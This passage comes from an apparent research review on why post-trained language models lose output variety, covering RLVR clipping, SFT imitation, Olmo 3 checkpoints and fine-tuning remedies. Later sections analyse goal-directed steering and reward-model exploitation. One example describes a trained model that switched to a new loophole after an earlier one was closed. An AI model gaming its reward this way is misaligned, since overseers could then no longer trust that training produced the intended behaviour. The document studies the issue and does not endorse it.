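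These limits, known as clipping, are proportional to a token's current probability. A token at 80% can rise to 96% before it reaches the upper limit, while one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Hao and colleagues found that clipping mostly affected tokens with low probabilities. The upper limit therefore tends to keep entropy lower by restricting how far unlikely tokens in correct answers can rise, while the lower limit tends to keep it higher by restricting how far unlikely tokens in wrong answers can fall.

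*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two limits have these opposite effects under simplified conditions. The proof requires one token to hold nearly all the probability at a given position, which is often true of language models. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave its top token at least 90% probability at 78% of positions before RL and at 92% of positions after 360 training steps. When Park and colleagues started from random weights, so that every token was about equally likely, clipping had no consistent effect on entropy.

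They also tested the result with AdamW on a real model. After one shared update, they made four copies of the model and its optimiser, then gave each the same second update with no limits, only the upper limit, only the lower limit, or both. The upper limit lowered entropy and the lower limit raised it, whether or not the other was active. The upper limit's effect was more than twice as large.

Clipping can lower entropy even when rewards carry no information about which answers are better. Several experiments have rewarded answers at random. Because these rewards are uncorrelated with the answers' probabilities, the covariance rule predicts no change in entropy on average. But Park and colleagues saw entropy fall in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models with both clipping limits at 0.2.

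Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the random-reward training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without clipping. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, although clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. To explain the rise, they calculated the small effects that the covariance rule ignores. In a choice between two options, unclipped random updates lower entropy on average if the more likely option has a probability below about 82%, and raise it if the probability is above that. Random rewards without clipping can therefore make an already confident model less certain.

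In these runs, the policy became more deterministic even though the random rewards favoured no answer over any other. Low entropy is therefore not a reliable sign that a model has learned to pursue its reward.

With real rewards, clipping explains only part of the fall in entropy. Park and colleagues found that entropy still fell when they removed the upper limit and kept the lower one, although this setting had raised entropy under random rewards. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made only one update per batch, so the new and old policies were the same when the update began and there was nothing to clip. The entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B still dropped from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly within 50 steps, much as it did with eight updates per batch.

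Jin and colleagues found a larger difference with the same model, with entropy at 0.12 for one update per batch and 0.018 for four. Learning rates may explain some of the disagreement, since Xu and colleagues used a rate nearly three times as high for single updates as for repeated ones. Entropy fell in both studies even when clipping had no effect, so reinforcing already likely answers must account for much of the collapse.

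### Raising the upper limit

If the upper limit holds back rare correct steps, raising it should preserve variety. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does this by setting a larger value for the upper limit than for the lower one. When Jin and colleagues raised only the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, entropy increased during training instead of collapsing. It was 0.54, compared with 0.018 under the usual setting. Raising only the lower limit to 0.28 made the collapse slightly worse.

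The table shows how average scores on mathematics benchmarks changed when researchers relaxed the upper limit. Single-attempt accuracy is the average over many samples, while pass@k allows k attempts.

| Experiment | Upper limit | Single-attempt accuracy | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, k = 64 | 0.2 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Same model | 0.28 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Park and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, k = 32 | 0.2 | 38.0% | 53.5% |
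| Same model | None | 38.2% | 58.5% |

In both experiments, the extra variety helped when the model had many attempts but made little difference when it had only one. Park and colleagues' figures are averages over three training runs, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points for each pass@32 score. They also trained a smaller model with 15 combinations of the two limits. Combinations that preserved more entropy tended to produce a higher pass@32 but showed no clear trend in single-attempt accuracy.

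However, the higher limit reduced average pass@64 from 52.5% to 49.3% on Jin and colleagues' two tests outside mathematics, one of coding and one of following instructions. Higher entropy can make a model's mistakes more varied, as well as its solutions.

Removing clipping altogether can also make training unstable. Chen and colleagues trained a Llama model on random rewards without clipping, and its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Around step 150, the gradients exploded and the model's performance dropped sharply.

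### Does the policy lose errors or solutions?

A fall in entropy can come from dropping wrong answers, from dropping correct ones, or from settling on one way to word the same solution. Yu and colleagues separate some of these with an exact formula. If q is the probability of a correct answer, then

total entropy = h(q) + q · H(correct) + (1 − q) · H(wrong)

The term h(q) is the uncertainty about whether the answer will be correct. H(correct) is the entropy among correct answers, and H(wrong) is the entropy among wrong ones.

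In the earlier example, with correct answers at 48% and 32% and a wrong one at 20%, the formula gives 0.50 + 0.8 · 0.67 + 0, or 1.04 nats. If the policy drops the wrong answer, leaving the correct ones at 60% and 40%, entropy falls to 0.67 nats without the loss of any correct answer. If it then drops the rarer correct answer, entropy falls to zero, and all of this second decline is lost variety. A graph of total entropy would show the two declines as one continuous fall.

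Yu and colleagues compared correct and wrong answers to the same questions in 12 models. Average token entropy was higher for the wrong answers in all 12, and the difference was statistically clear in 10. Some of the fall in entropy during RLVR should therefore come from models making fewer mistakes.

But some correct solutions also became rarer. Yu and colleagues grouped valid solutions by mathematical strategy, using an automatic classification checked against human judgments. They then calculated the effective number of strategies, a count that gives less weight to rare ones. After ordinary GRPO, this number was 94% of the base model's for the 3-billion-parameter model and 90% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Across all six training methods, the figures ranged from 84% to almost 100%.

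The lowest figures, 84% and 86%, came from a method called GTPO, which drove token entropy close to zero early in training but still kept most of the measured strategies. This may be partly because policy entropy is an average per token, and solutions are long. At 0.018 nats per token, a 1,000-token solution has about 18 nats of entropy in total, enough for millions of different texts. The policy could keep several approaches by staying uncertain at the few tokens where strategies diverge, even if it is nearly certain of all the others.

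Pass@k is another way to measure what a model can still solve after training, since a model that has lost its only route to a correct answer will fail even with many attempts. The next table compares base models with the same models after GRPO. For single-attempt accuracy, Yu and colleagues always chose the most likely token, while Jin and colleagues averaged over 64 samples.

| Model and test | Single attempt, base | Single attempt, after RLVR | pass@64, base | pass@64, after RLVR |
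|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 (Yu and colleagues) | 48.6% | 63.8% | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 (same study) | 36.0% | 71.8% | 94.8% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 (Jin and colleagues) | 43.8% | 72.1% | 95.6% | 90.8% |
| Same model, AIME 2025 | 3.8% | 14.9% | 33.3% | 56.7% |
| Same model, average of five mathematics tests | 20.4% | 45.0% | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| Same model, instruction following | 22.7% | 29.8% | 80.5% | 70.4% |

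Single-attempt accuracy rose in every comparison, while pass@64 rose in three and fell in three. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the two larger models solved slightly fewer problems with 64 attempts than their base models did. This fits what Yue and colleagues (2025, cited by Yu and colleagues) found earlier, that RLVR mainly makes a base model's existing solutions more reliable and can reduce the number of problems the model solves with many attempts.

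On AIME 2025, however, the share of problems solved within 64 attempts rose from 33.3% to 56.7%, a gain of seven problems on a test of only 30. This shows that a policy can lose nearly all its token entropy and still find correct answers that its base model missed in the same number of attempts. It doesn't prove that RLVR created new abilities, because the base model might have solved those problems with more attempts.

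The losses also depend on the number of updates per batch. With one update instead of four, Jin and colleagues' model reached a pass@64 of 96.8% on MATH500, slightly above the base model, and averaged 74.4% on the five mathematics tests. But its pass@64 on instruction following fell from 80.5% to 72.9%. The training data contained only mathematics, so the narrowing had spread to a task the model was not rewarded for.

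Pass@64 may not reveal a loss of variety, because a model that solves every problem in only one way can score as well as one that can use several. It also counts a correct final answer as a success even if the reasoning is faulty. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, methods that preserved more strategies tended to have a higher pass@64, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across six training methods on the smaller model and 1.0 across five on the larger. These correlations rest on very few methods, each with only one training run.

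## Comparing checkpoints: at which training stage variety is lost

Many of the RLVR experiments started from a base model, but a typical chatbot has gone through SFT and preference tuning before any RLVR. Each of these stages could narrow its answers. Some developers release a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from the end of every stage. Researchers can give all the checkpoints the same prompts, sample many answers to each prompt and measure how varied the answers are. They attribute any difference in variety between consecutive checkpoints to the stage between them.

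Comparing checkpoints shows at which stage variety was lost, but not how much each stage would have removed on its own. If SFT cuts a model's ten holiday suggestions to two, preference tuning can remove only one more, even if it would have removed nine had it been applied first.

### The davinci models

In 2023, researchers at Conjecture tested whether RLHF had caused the behaviour janus had described. They compared next-token entropy across the base model code-davinci-002, the supervised text-davinci-002, and its RLHF-trained successor, text-davinci-003. When asked for a random number, text-davinci-002 settled on 97, but text-davinci-003 did not. Across four prompts, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than the tuned models'. The researchers concluded that mode collapse was more common in the supervised model than in the RLHF model, and suggested that RLHF's KL penalty keeps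 entropy close to the reference model's.

Readers objected that the researchers had first used the original davinci as their base model, although both tuned models were built on code-davinci-002. On one prompt davinci had the lowest entropy of the three, but after adding code-davinci-002 the researchers found no case in which the base model's entropy was so clearly the lowest. One reader who had written a lot of poetry with the models found text-davinci-003 far more repetitive than text-davinci-002, and pointed out that next-token entropy can miss this kind of sameness. The researchers had also tried embedding distances, but gave up on them because similar texts came out far apart.

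Four short prompts about random numbers are weak evidence about stories or opinions. OpenAI had also published too little about the two tuned models to justify treating them as successive stages of one pipeline.

### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

The Olmo 3 developers released the training data and a checkpoint from every stage. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of these checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters. One was the base model. Three came from the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and three from the Instruct line, which answers directly. The other six, called RL-Zero, came from applying RL to the base model without SFT or DPO.

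The 15 tasks covered summarisation, coding, mathematics, factual questions, following instructions, writing stories and discussing contested values. Each model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and most tasks had 500 prompts. The researchers removed the Think models' written reasoning before measuring, so the results describe only final answers. The table shows the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

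| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Remaining at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, SFT caused the largest loss of diversity on all 15 tasks, ranging from 45% on an instruction-following test to 80% on one of the news summarisation tasks. Sampling temperature cannot explain this loss, because all models were sampled at 0.6, which reduced the base model's diversity by only 11% compared with its recommended setting of 1.0.

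In the Instruct line, the stage with the largest loss varied more by task. It was SFT on nine tasks, including stories and questions about values, and DPO on the other six. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, SFT removed 8% of the base model's diversity and DPO removed 48%.

However, the Instruct line's SFT started from the Think-SFT checkpoint, not the base model, so the 38% loss reflects two rounds of SFT. The Think round reduced diversity to 38% of the base model's level, and the Instruct round raised it to 62%, with answers becoming more varied on 13 of the 15 tasks. SFT can therefore add variety as well as remove it, even within one family of models.

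Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. The Think line's SFT examples came from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct line's came from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. This is plausible, but the two SFT rounds also differed in their starting model, in whether the examples contained reasoning, and in content such as calls to software functions. Nobody trained two versions that differed only in how many models supplied the examples.

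The DPO figures are also hard to compare, because the Think model had much less variety left before DPO. DPO removed about 11% of the remaining variety in the Think line and 37% in the Instruct line. The Instruct line also used different preference data, which included extra conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. Both lines ended with about the same amount of variety, so preventing the loss at one stage might just cause it to happen at the next.

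### How much did RL contribute?

The 93% that RL-Zero retained is easy to over-interpret, because a policy that has changed little will keep most of its variety, and most of these models had not improved much. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they answered 50 to 61% correctly at the first attempt, close to the base model's 56%.

One RL-Zero model, trained longer on code, is more informative. Its single-attempt success rate on the HumanEval programming test rose from the base model's 1.6% to 66.5%. The embedding distance between its programs was 0.44, slightly above the base model's 0.41. RL greatly improved the model without reducing variety across all its answers, although its correct programs were more alike than the base model's few correct ones.

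RL narrowed the Instruct model's answers on GSM8K. DPO had raised the embedding distance between answers from 0.105 to 0.141, and RL then lowered it to 0.078. Accuracy rose only from 77% to 80% during RL, and the distance between correct answers fell just as sharply, from 0.137 to 0.074, so fewer mistakes explain little of the lost variety. The loss is consistent with RL reinforcing the solutions the model already produced most often, but the checkpoints alone cannot establish that this was the cause.

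A policy can lose most of its token entropy and still give varied answers, so these results are consistent with the entropy collapse in other RLVR experiments.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers only, to separate the loss of good alternatives from the removal of mistakes. On GSM8K, the average distance between all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in Think, a drop of 0.121. Among correct answers, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. By this calculation, about 70% of the loss was narrowing among correct answers, and the rest came from making fewer mistakes.

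The researchers' own summary gives somewhat different figures for the share due to narrowing among correct answers: 83% for following instructions, 57 to 64% for mathematics, 38% for a set of basic Python problems called MBPP, and less than 10% for HumanEval. But the average distances they report for MBPP imply about 65% for Think. Correct MBPP solutions also became much more alike on a separate measure of program structure, with the average difference falling from 0.93 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The HumanEval figure is uncertain because the calculation needs at least two correct answers to a problem, and the base model solved few of the problems.

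Even the base model's correct answers to mathematics problems did not vary much. On GSM8K, their Vendi score was 1.7, compared with 1.3 for Think's.

Stories and opinions cannot be split this way because there is no answer key. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested questions about values, both lines lost 78% of the base model's diversity. According to a classifier, the Think model's answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, while the Instruct model's agreed slightly more. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of opinions or inconsistency.

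### Imitation as a fifth cause

In the Think line, most of the variety disappeared before anyone used a preference judgment, a reward model or RL. Zhang and colleagues' Tülu 3 model had also lost variety by the end of SFT. None of the four proposed causes can operate during SFT. A simpler explanation, which adds a fifth cause, is that SFT teaches a model to imitate the answers in its training data, so a narrow range of examples produces a narrow range of answers.

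The other causes may still matter at later training stages. Typicality bias, or DPO's tendency to magnify small preferences, could explain some of the Instruct model's 23% loss of variety at the DPO stage. Self-reinforcing RL updates could explain the model's loss of variety on GSM8K. The Olmo 3 comparison provides little evidence about reward-model exploitation, because neither line used a separate reward model trained on preferences.

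Imitation may also pass on a collapse that one of the other causes produced in another model. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had already been through RL when they generated the Think line's examples. If RL had narrowed their answers, SFT could have passed that narrowness on to Olmo 3, just as text-davinci-002 may have inherited a collapse from the models that generated its samples. Comparing the student's checkpoints cannot show why the teachers' answers became narrow. An experiment that changes the training data can at least show whether narrow data is enough to cause collapse.

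Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, ran such an experiment with synthetic short stories labelled by topic. They made training sets of about 200,000 stories, spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics, and used SFT to train a 2.5-billion-parameter model on each set. Models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. The same happened when they varied the kinds of narrator persona instead. The method and the number of examples stayed the same, so the variety of the data must have made the difference.

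Their other results suggest that imitating the training data more closely can reduce variety further. When they fine-tuned models on Tülu 3's SFT data, models that fitted the data more closely wrote less varied stories, as did models trained on more examples. Among the publicly released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied stories. This comparison does not isolate the effect of SFT, because both developers also used preference tuning.

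### Keeping the base model's choice of subject

Springer and colleagues used this explanation to design a remedy. They treat writing an answer as two choices, what to write about and how to write it:

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and z is the answer's subject matter, such as its topic, setting and characters. The sum runs over all possible z. R is the probability of choosing z, and Q is the probability of y given z. Ordinary SFT trains the model to match both the R and the Q of the fine-tuning data. The aim is instead to learn the new Q while keeping the R from pretraining.

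To make R visible, they added short tags such as "LOCATION: Baghdad" to the pretraining documents, before the passages they described. The fine-tuning examples also had tags, but the training loss ignored nearly all of them, so SFT taught the model to write an answer for given tags without directly teaching it which tags to choose. Given a prompt, the finished model writes its own tags and then an answer that matches them.

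The story diversity score was the average entropy of eight attributes, including location, genre and the main character's name. For the 2.5-billion-parameter models, it was 8.56 for the base model, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 with the tags. The method therefore prevented about 85% of the loss. Average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning was 62.3% with the tags and 62.4% with ordinary SFT. When the model trained with tags answered without them, its diversity score dropped to 7.01. The benefits also mostly disappeared without tagged pretraining, so a developer cannot simply apply the method to an existing base model.

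### Fine-tuning towards human variety

If SFT copies the variety of its data, varied data should be able to repair a collapsed model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tested this with human answers to three large opinion surveys. The study measured how often two independent answers to the same question match. If p(a) is the probability of answer a, the chance of a match is

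C = Σ p(a)²

With four equally likely answers, C is 0.25. The model's C divided by the human C is above 1 when the model's answers are less varied than the population's, and below 1 when they are more varied.

Before fine-tuning, three of the four small instruction-tuned models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level. After training on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four had median ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey. Early in training, however, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose to 2.2 before falling with more data. A small amount of fine-tuning can therefore narrow a model even when the data are varied.

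On programming problems, two Qwen models wrote more varied code than human programmers, and two Gemma models wrote less varied code than them. Fine-tuning on human solutions brought the variety of all four models' code closer to the human level.

A theorem in the paper explains why more data should help:

|C(data) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(data ‖ model)

If the KL divergence is 0.01, for example, the two probabilities of a match can differ by at most 0.1. A model that closely fits the distribution behind its training data must therefore have nearly the same variety, so a close fit to narrow data guarantees narrow answers. Survey data are unusually good for restoring variety because they contain many people's answers to the same question. Millions of examples from two related language models may cover many prompts but offer little variety in the answers to each.

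### Can prompting restore the variety?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning that a user can't undo it without further training. They tested whether reasoning first was reducing variety in the Olmo Think models by inserting an empty reasoning section, so that the models answered directly. They did not ask the Olmo models for varied answers, which may explain why their conclusion seems to conflict with the gains from Verbalized Sampling, which restored a little over half of the variety that Tülu 3 had lost.

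On 12 of the 15 tasks, the fully trained Think model's embedding distance rose or fell by less than 0.06. It changed more on the three summarisation tasks. The table gives their results, with quality measured by how often a model judge preferred the generated summary to a reference summary.

| Task | Base, distance | Think, distance | Think without reasoning, distance | Think, wins | Think without reasoning, wins |
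|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
| XSum | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |

These figures contradict the researchers' statement that diversity did not recover on any task. Some of the added variety probably came from poor summaries, since quality fell on all three tasks. But on CNN/DailyMail, the model without reasoning had nearly 80% of the base model's diversity and won a slightly higher share of comparisons than the base model (48%). On that task, at least, the trained weights could still produce much of the original variety at about the original quality.

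To increase variety, Springer and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to brainstorm ideas before writing a story, or to write several different stories in one conversation. These prompts helped, especially the request for several stories, but as with Verbalized Sampling, the results were still less varied than the base models'.

How much a prompt can recover also depends on how far training has gone. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on everyday decisions between two options that reflected opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. In each run, all the training answers favoured the same side. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama 3.1 model and a Gemma 4 model, and also tested DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on the Llama model, saving checkpoints throughout each run.

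With a neutral prompt, the SFT models chose the trained side on almost every new question well before they had seen all the training data once. Explicit instructions to answer from the opposing side worked well at first but failed more often as training continued, with the model choosing the trained side whichever view the prompt requested. Models trained with DPO and RLHF also became less able to answer from the opposing side, and the decline was greater when the KL penalty was weaker. Models could argue for the opposing side in their own words until later in training than they could select it from two options, but this ability also declined.

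In most failures, the model could no longer identify which option matched the requested view. Less often, it recognised the right option but did not choose it. Dierking and colleagues then fine-tuned the models only to recognise which option expressed which view. This restored much of their ability to answer from either side when instructed, though their default answers still mostly favoured the trained side. The training data were deliberately one-sided, so ordinary post-training may impair this ability less. Even so, a prompt that works on one checkpoint may fail on a later one.

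## Arguments: which causes would predict the pursuit of outcomes

A model that always gives the same answer might be pursuing a result, or it might just have a habit. We can test which by changing the situation so that the usual answer no longer produces that result, and seeing whether the model achieves it another way.

Three models might all recommend Rouen to everyone who asks for a day trip from Paris, but answer differently when told that no trains are running to Rouen today. A model that still says to take the train to Rouen has a habit. One that suggests the bus to Rouen may be steering travellers to Rouen. One that suggests the train to Reims seems to be aiming at a good day out, with Rouen only as a means.

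*The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as a physical process that moves predictably towards a small set of end states, from many starting points and despite disturbances. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl meets this definition, although few people would say that it pursues anything. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents more strictly, as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. The marble fails this test because it would roll downhill whatever effect that had.

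A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because a model may be unable to find another route. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore gives an agent ordinary capability tests before changing its environment.

### Low entropy and steering in a small grid

In a three-by-three grid, the goal is the middle square of the left column, and the usual start is the middle square of the right column. The table compares four policies from all eight possible starting squares.

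| Policy | Randomness in the route | Starts from which it reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Always move left | None | 2 of 8 |
| Move left to the edge, then up or down to the goal | None | 8 of 8 |
| Pick one of the shortest paths at random | Up to 1.6 bits per trip | 8 of 8 |
| Move in a random direction each time | 2 bits per move | Only by luck |

From the usual start, the first three policies behave identically, because the only shortest path is two moves to the left. If the start is the top right corner instead, the policy that always moves left gets stuck in the top left corner. The policy that picks among shortest paths now has three to choose from, so its entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. It still reaches the goal every time.

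The first policy shows that low entropy is not sufficient for steering, and the third shows that it is not necessary. The second policy has zero entropy and steers, so low entropy does not rule out steering.

A policy can pass one kind of test and fail another. If a wall blocks the centre square, the second policy fails even from the usual start, because it keeps selecting the move left. A policy that computes a route on whatever map it receives would go around the wall. A fair report of such a test lists the disturbances a policy can handle, rather than just calling it outcome-directed.

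### What each cause predicts

A model that imitates narrow examples gives answers about as narrow as the examples, but how it reacts to a disturbance depends on what they contain. If a thousand transcripts show one technician repairing the same router and trying something else whenever a fix fails, a model could learn both a narrow style and a way of working around obstacles. It would learn neither from a thousand varied poems. Imitation can therefore copy steering toward outcomes from the people or models who wrote the examples, but the narrowness of the examples does not produce it.

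Typicality bias raises the reference model's probabilities to a power greater than one, which favours answers that were already likely. After a disturbance, the tuned model should continue the altered text with whatever is most likely under the reference model. It will return to its old ending if that ending is still likely, and end differently if not.

The formula sharpens whole answers rather than single tokens, so its effect can look like planning. Suppose a base model starts its reply to "Are bugs real?" with "Yes" 60% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely explanations. The other 40% of the time, it starts with "There" and always says there is no one answer. Each "Yes" answer has a probability of 6%, so the stock answer is the likeliest complete text. An exponent of 2 raises its share from 40% to 82%. The policy now usually starts with "There" because of the words that follow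 it, but the formula has only shifted probability towards text that was already more likely.

An overconfident reward model makes the policy give the majority's favourite answer more often than a calibrated one would, which can strengthen steering that was already there. Suppose a coding assistant's first fix has failed, and the reference model tries another fix 20% of the time and gives up 80% of the time. If people prefer another attempt by 55 to 45, a calibrated reward at β = 0.1 raises the share of further attempts to 65%. An overconfident reward model with a score gap of 1 raises it to 99.98%. But the persistence comes from the reference model and the annotators. If people had slightly preferred giving up, the same overconfidence would have almost eliminated further attempts.

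In reward-model exploitation, training selects answers by their score, regardless of how they earn it. If one trick raises the score on every prompt, such as adding a stock phrase, the policy only has to learn the habit of using it. If the trick works on some prompts and fails on others, a policy that adapts its method to the prompt will score higher.

In the mathematics experiment with a bonus for varied answers, developers closed one loophole and the next training run produced a model that used another. Reaching the same result by a different means shows flexibility in the training process, but it does not show that either finished model would have looked for a new loophole by itself. A commenter in a forum discussion of RLHF made the general point that we can know what a model was optimised for without knowing what it is optimising.

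RLVR also selects on results, which can favour steering when something sometimes blocks the usual method during training. Suppose this happens in a fraction d of the training tasks, and an adaptive policy recovers in a fraction s of those cases. A fixed routine then succeeds with probability 1 − d, and the adaptive policy with probability 1 − d + d · s. With d = 0.2 and s = 0.75, the success rates are 80% and 95%, so training favours the adaptive policy. With d = 0, both always succeed and earn the same reward. In the grid, a policy trained only from the usual start could just as well learn to move left every time.

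In both cases, each update can reinforce the answers the policy already gives most often, so entropy can fall whether or not the policy learns to adapt. Entropy fell even in experiments with random rewards. To predict whether a model will steer toward outcomes, we need to know whether its training tasks required it to, which a graph of entropy doesn't show.

The causes also differ in what they predict beyond a single answer. A standard reward model scores one answer at a time, so training on it does not favour a worse answer now that would lead to better ones in later conversations. In RLVR, a single task can include many steps and tool calls, and the reward may come only at the end. Training can then favour an early step whose benefit comes much later in the task. We cannot tell from the reward formula whether a policy would generalise from this to pursuing results beyond the task.

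| Cause | Effect on variety | When the usual answer no longer works | Beyond a single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of narrow examples | About as narrow as the examples | Does what the examples' writers did in similar situations | Copies whatever the examples contain |
| Typicality bias | Concentrates on the reference model's likeliest answers | Continues the new text in the likeliest way | No steering predicted |
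| Overconfident reward model | Concentrates on the majority's favourite | Gives the answer people prefer in the new situation, nearly every time | No steering predicted |
| Reward-model exploitation | Often falls, but can rise | Repeats the trick, or varies it if training required that | Possible if the score covers several turns |
| RLVR | Often falls, even among correct answers | Repeats a routine, or finds another route if training tasks required that | Possible within long tasks |

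### KL-penalised RL as a Bayesian update

Some researchers doubt that RL is the right description of preference tuning. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) start from the same formula for the optimal policy, π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. They treat the reference model as a prior belief and the exponential as evidence about which answers are good. The optimal policy is then the posterior, which is what a Bayesian reasoner would believe after seeing that evidence.

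"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" attributes RLHF's success to the KL penalty. RL without the penalty leads to degenerate text, whereas methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution work well even when they are not equivalent to RL. On this view, a tuned model is an updated text predictor, and its narrow answers reflect certainty. This seems to give little reason to expect an agent pursuing a reward.

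But a Bayesian update can itself produce steering. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for trajectories, which are sequences of situations over many steps. From the top right corner of the grid, a policy that moves at random has 64 equally likely sequences of three moves, and three of them reach the goal. If we condition on arrival, only those three remain, each with a probability of one third. This is the policy that picks a shortest path at random. The same calculation works from every starting square if we allow only as many moves as the shortest path needs.

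The strength of the update depends on β. Suppose reaching the goal in three moves earns a reward of 1, failing earns 0, and the random mover is the reference model. At β = 1, the optimal policy reaches the goal about 12% of the time, compared with 5% for the random mover. At β = 0.1, it reaches the goal 99.9% of the time. The Bayesian description is correct in both cases, but the policy at β = 0.1 is outcome-directed by any practical test.

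The idea that the reward is evidence is also less plausible when β is small. Since exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, setting β to 0.1 has the same effect as counting each piece of evidence ten times. As β approaches zero, the posterior puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, just as reward maximisation would. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the related point that the update is modest only when the penalty is strong.

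The equivalence also describes only the policy that training would eventually reach, not how the policy changes during training. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not yet explain some regularities in those changes, including a roughly linear relation between average reward and the square root of the KL divergence. And many RLVR pipelines have no KL penalty, so their optimal policy is not a posterior of this kind.

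### The forum debate: does collapse need a goal to explain it?

Janus's comparison of a collapsed model to a goal-directed agent started a long argument on the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared. A commenter called xuan proposed that a language model is a mixture of conversational agents. It first samples a goal for the conversation, then writes words that suit that goal:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(goal | prompt) · P(answer | goal, prompt)

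The sum runs over all possible goals. If annotators rate every answer on a single scale of goodness, tuning could shift the model towards the few goals whose answers score well on it. The answers would then vary less because the model would draw on fewer goals. Xuan predicted less collapse if annotators answered several questions, such as whether a reply was interesting, helpful or accurate.

Gwern Branwen agreed and described the tuned model as having settled on a single agent. He thought this explained why the random numbers stayed fairly evenly distributed in a Python session. People with very different aims get the same kind of output from Python, so knowing the agent doesn't help predict the next number.

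Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, suspected that fine-tuning largely teaches a model to give the answer it would give at a temperature of zero, because that answer is the most likely to be correct or reasonable. He argued that Janus's observations on unfamiliar prompts would look the same if the main effect were to scale up all the logits, which would make likely tokens even likelier on any subject. This simpler explanation would not require the model to have a goal.

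Janus's temperature experiment does not fit the literal version of this idea, in which tuning multiplies every logit by a constant k. If that were so, sampling at temperature k would restore the original model. At a temperature of 1.9, janus saw stock phrases persist until the text turned into nonsense. If k were above 1.9, the text should have stayed coherent, because the sampling would still have been colder than the base model at temperature 1. If k were below 1.9, the stock phrases should have given way to the base model's usual variety. Christiano had already said that fine-tuning obviously did something slightly more sophisticated than uniform scaling.

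Even if uniform scaling is ruled out, the narrowing can be explained without goals. In the example with "Yes" and "There", sharpening whole answers reverses which first token is more likely, which scaling the first-token logits cannot do. Applying an exponent of 2 to the first token alone would raise the share of "Yes" from 60% to 69%, but applying it to whole answers cuts the share to 18%. Another comment in the thread described a similar effect, in which a base model may already look ahead to some plausible continuations, and tuning may teach it to give those much more weight without any extra planning.

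Both sides have trouble explaining why the tuned model prefers 97 as a random number. One commenter asked what conversational goal could make 97 the best choice, and found Christiano's explanation more convincing. But janus found little relation between the base and tuned models' rankings of numbers, so making the likeliest tokens likelier does not lead to 97 either. Imitation is a better candidate, because the tuned model learned from highly rated samples and could have learned a preference for 97 from them. OpenAI has not published the data needed to check this.

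The attractors can also be explained without goals. One commenter argued that tuning makes a model's text resemble text from a slightly different world, in which people hedge more and quarrel less. If so, text interrupted by something unlikely in that world should drift back to what is normal there. As a comparison, the commenter inserted "you are a murderer" into a wedding toast and found that the text still became wholesome again.

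Another reader asked for stricter evidence of steering. In the replies about bugs, the middle sentences changed but had no influence on the last one, which still left the matter to the individual. The reader would have found it much better evidence if the steps had changed with the premises but still argued for the same conclusion. The reader added that the OpenAI model that turned every story into a wedding party might have met this standard, if anyone could reproduce it.

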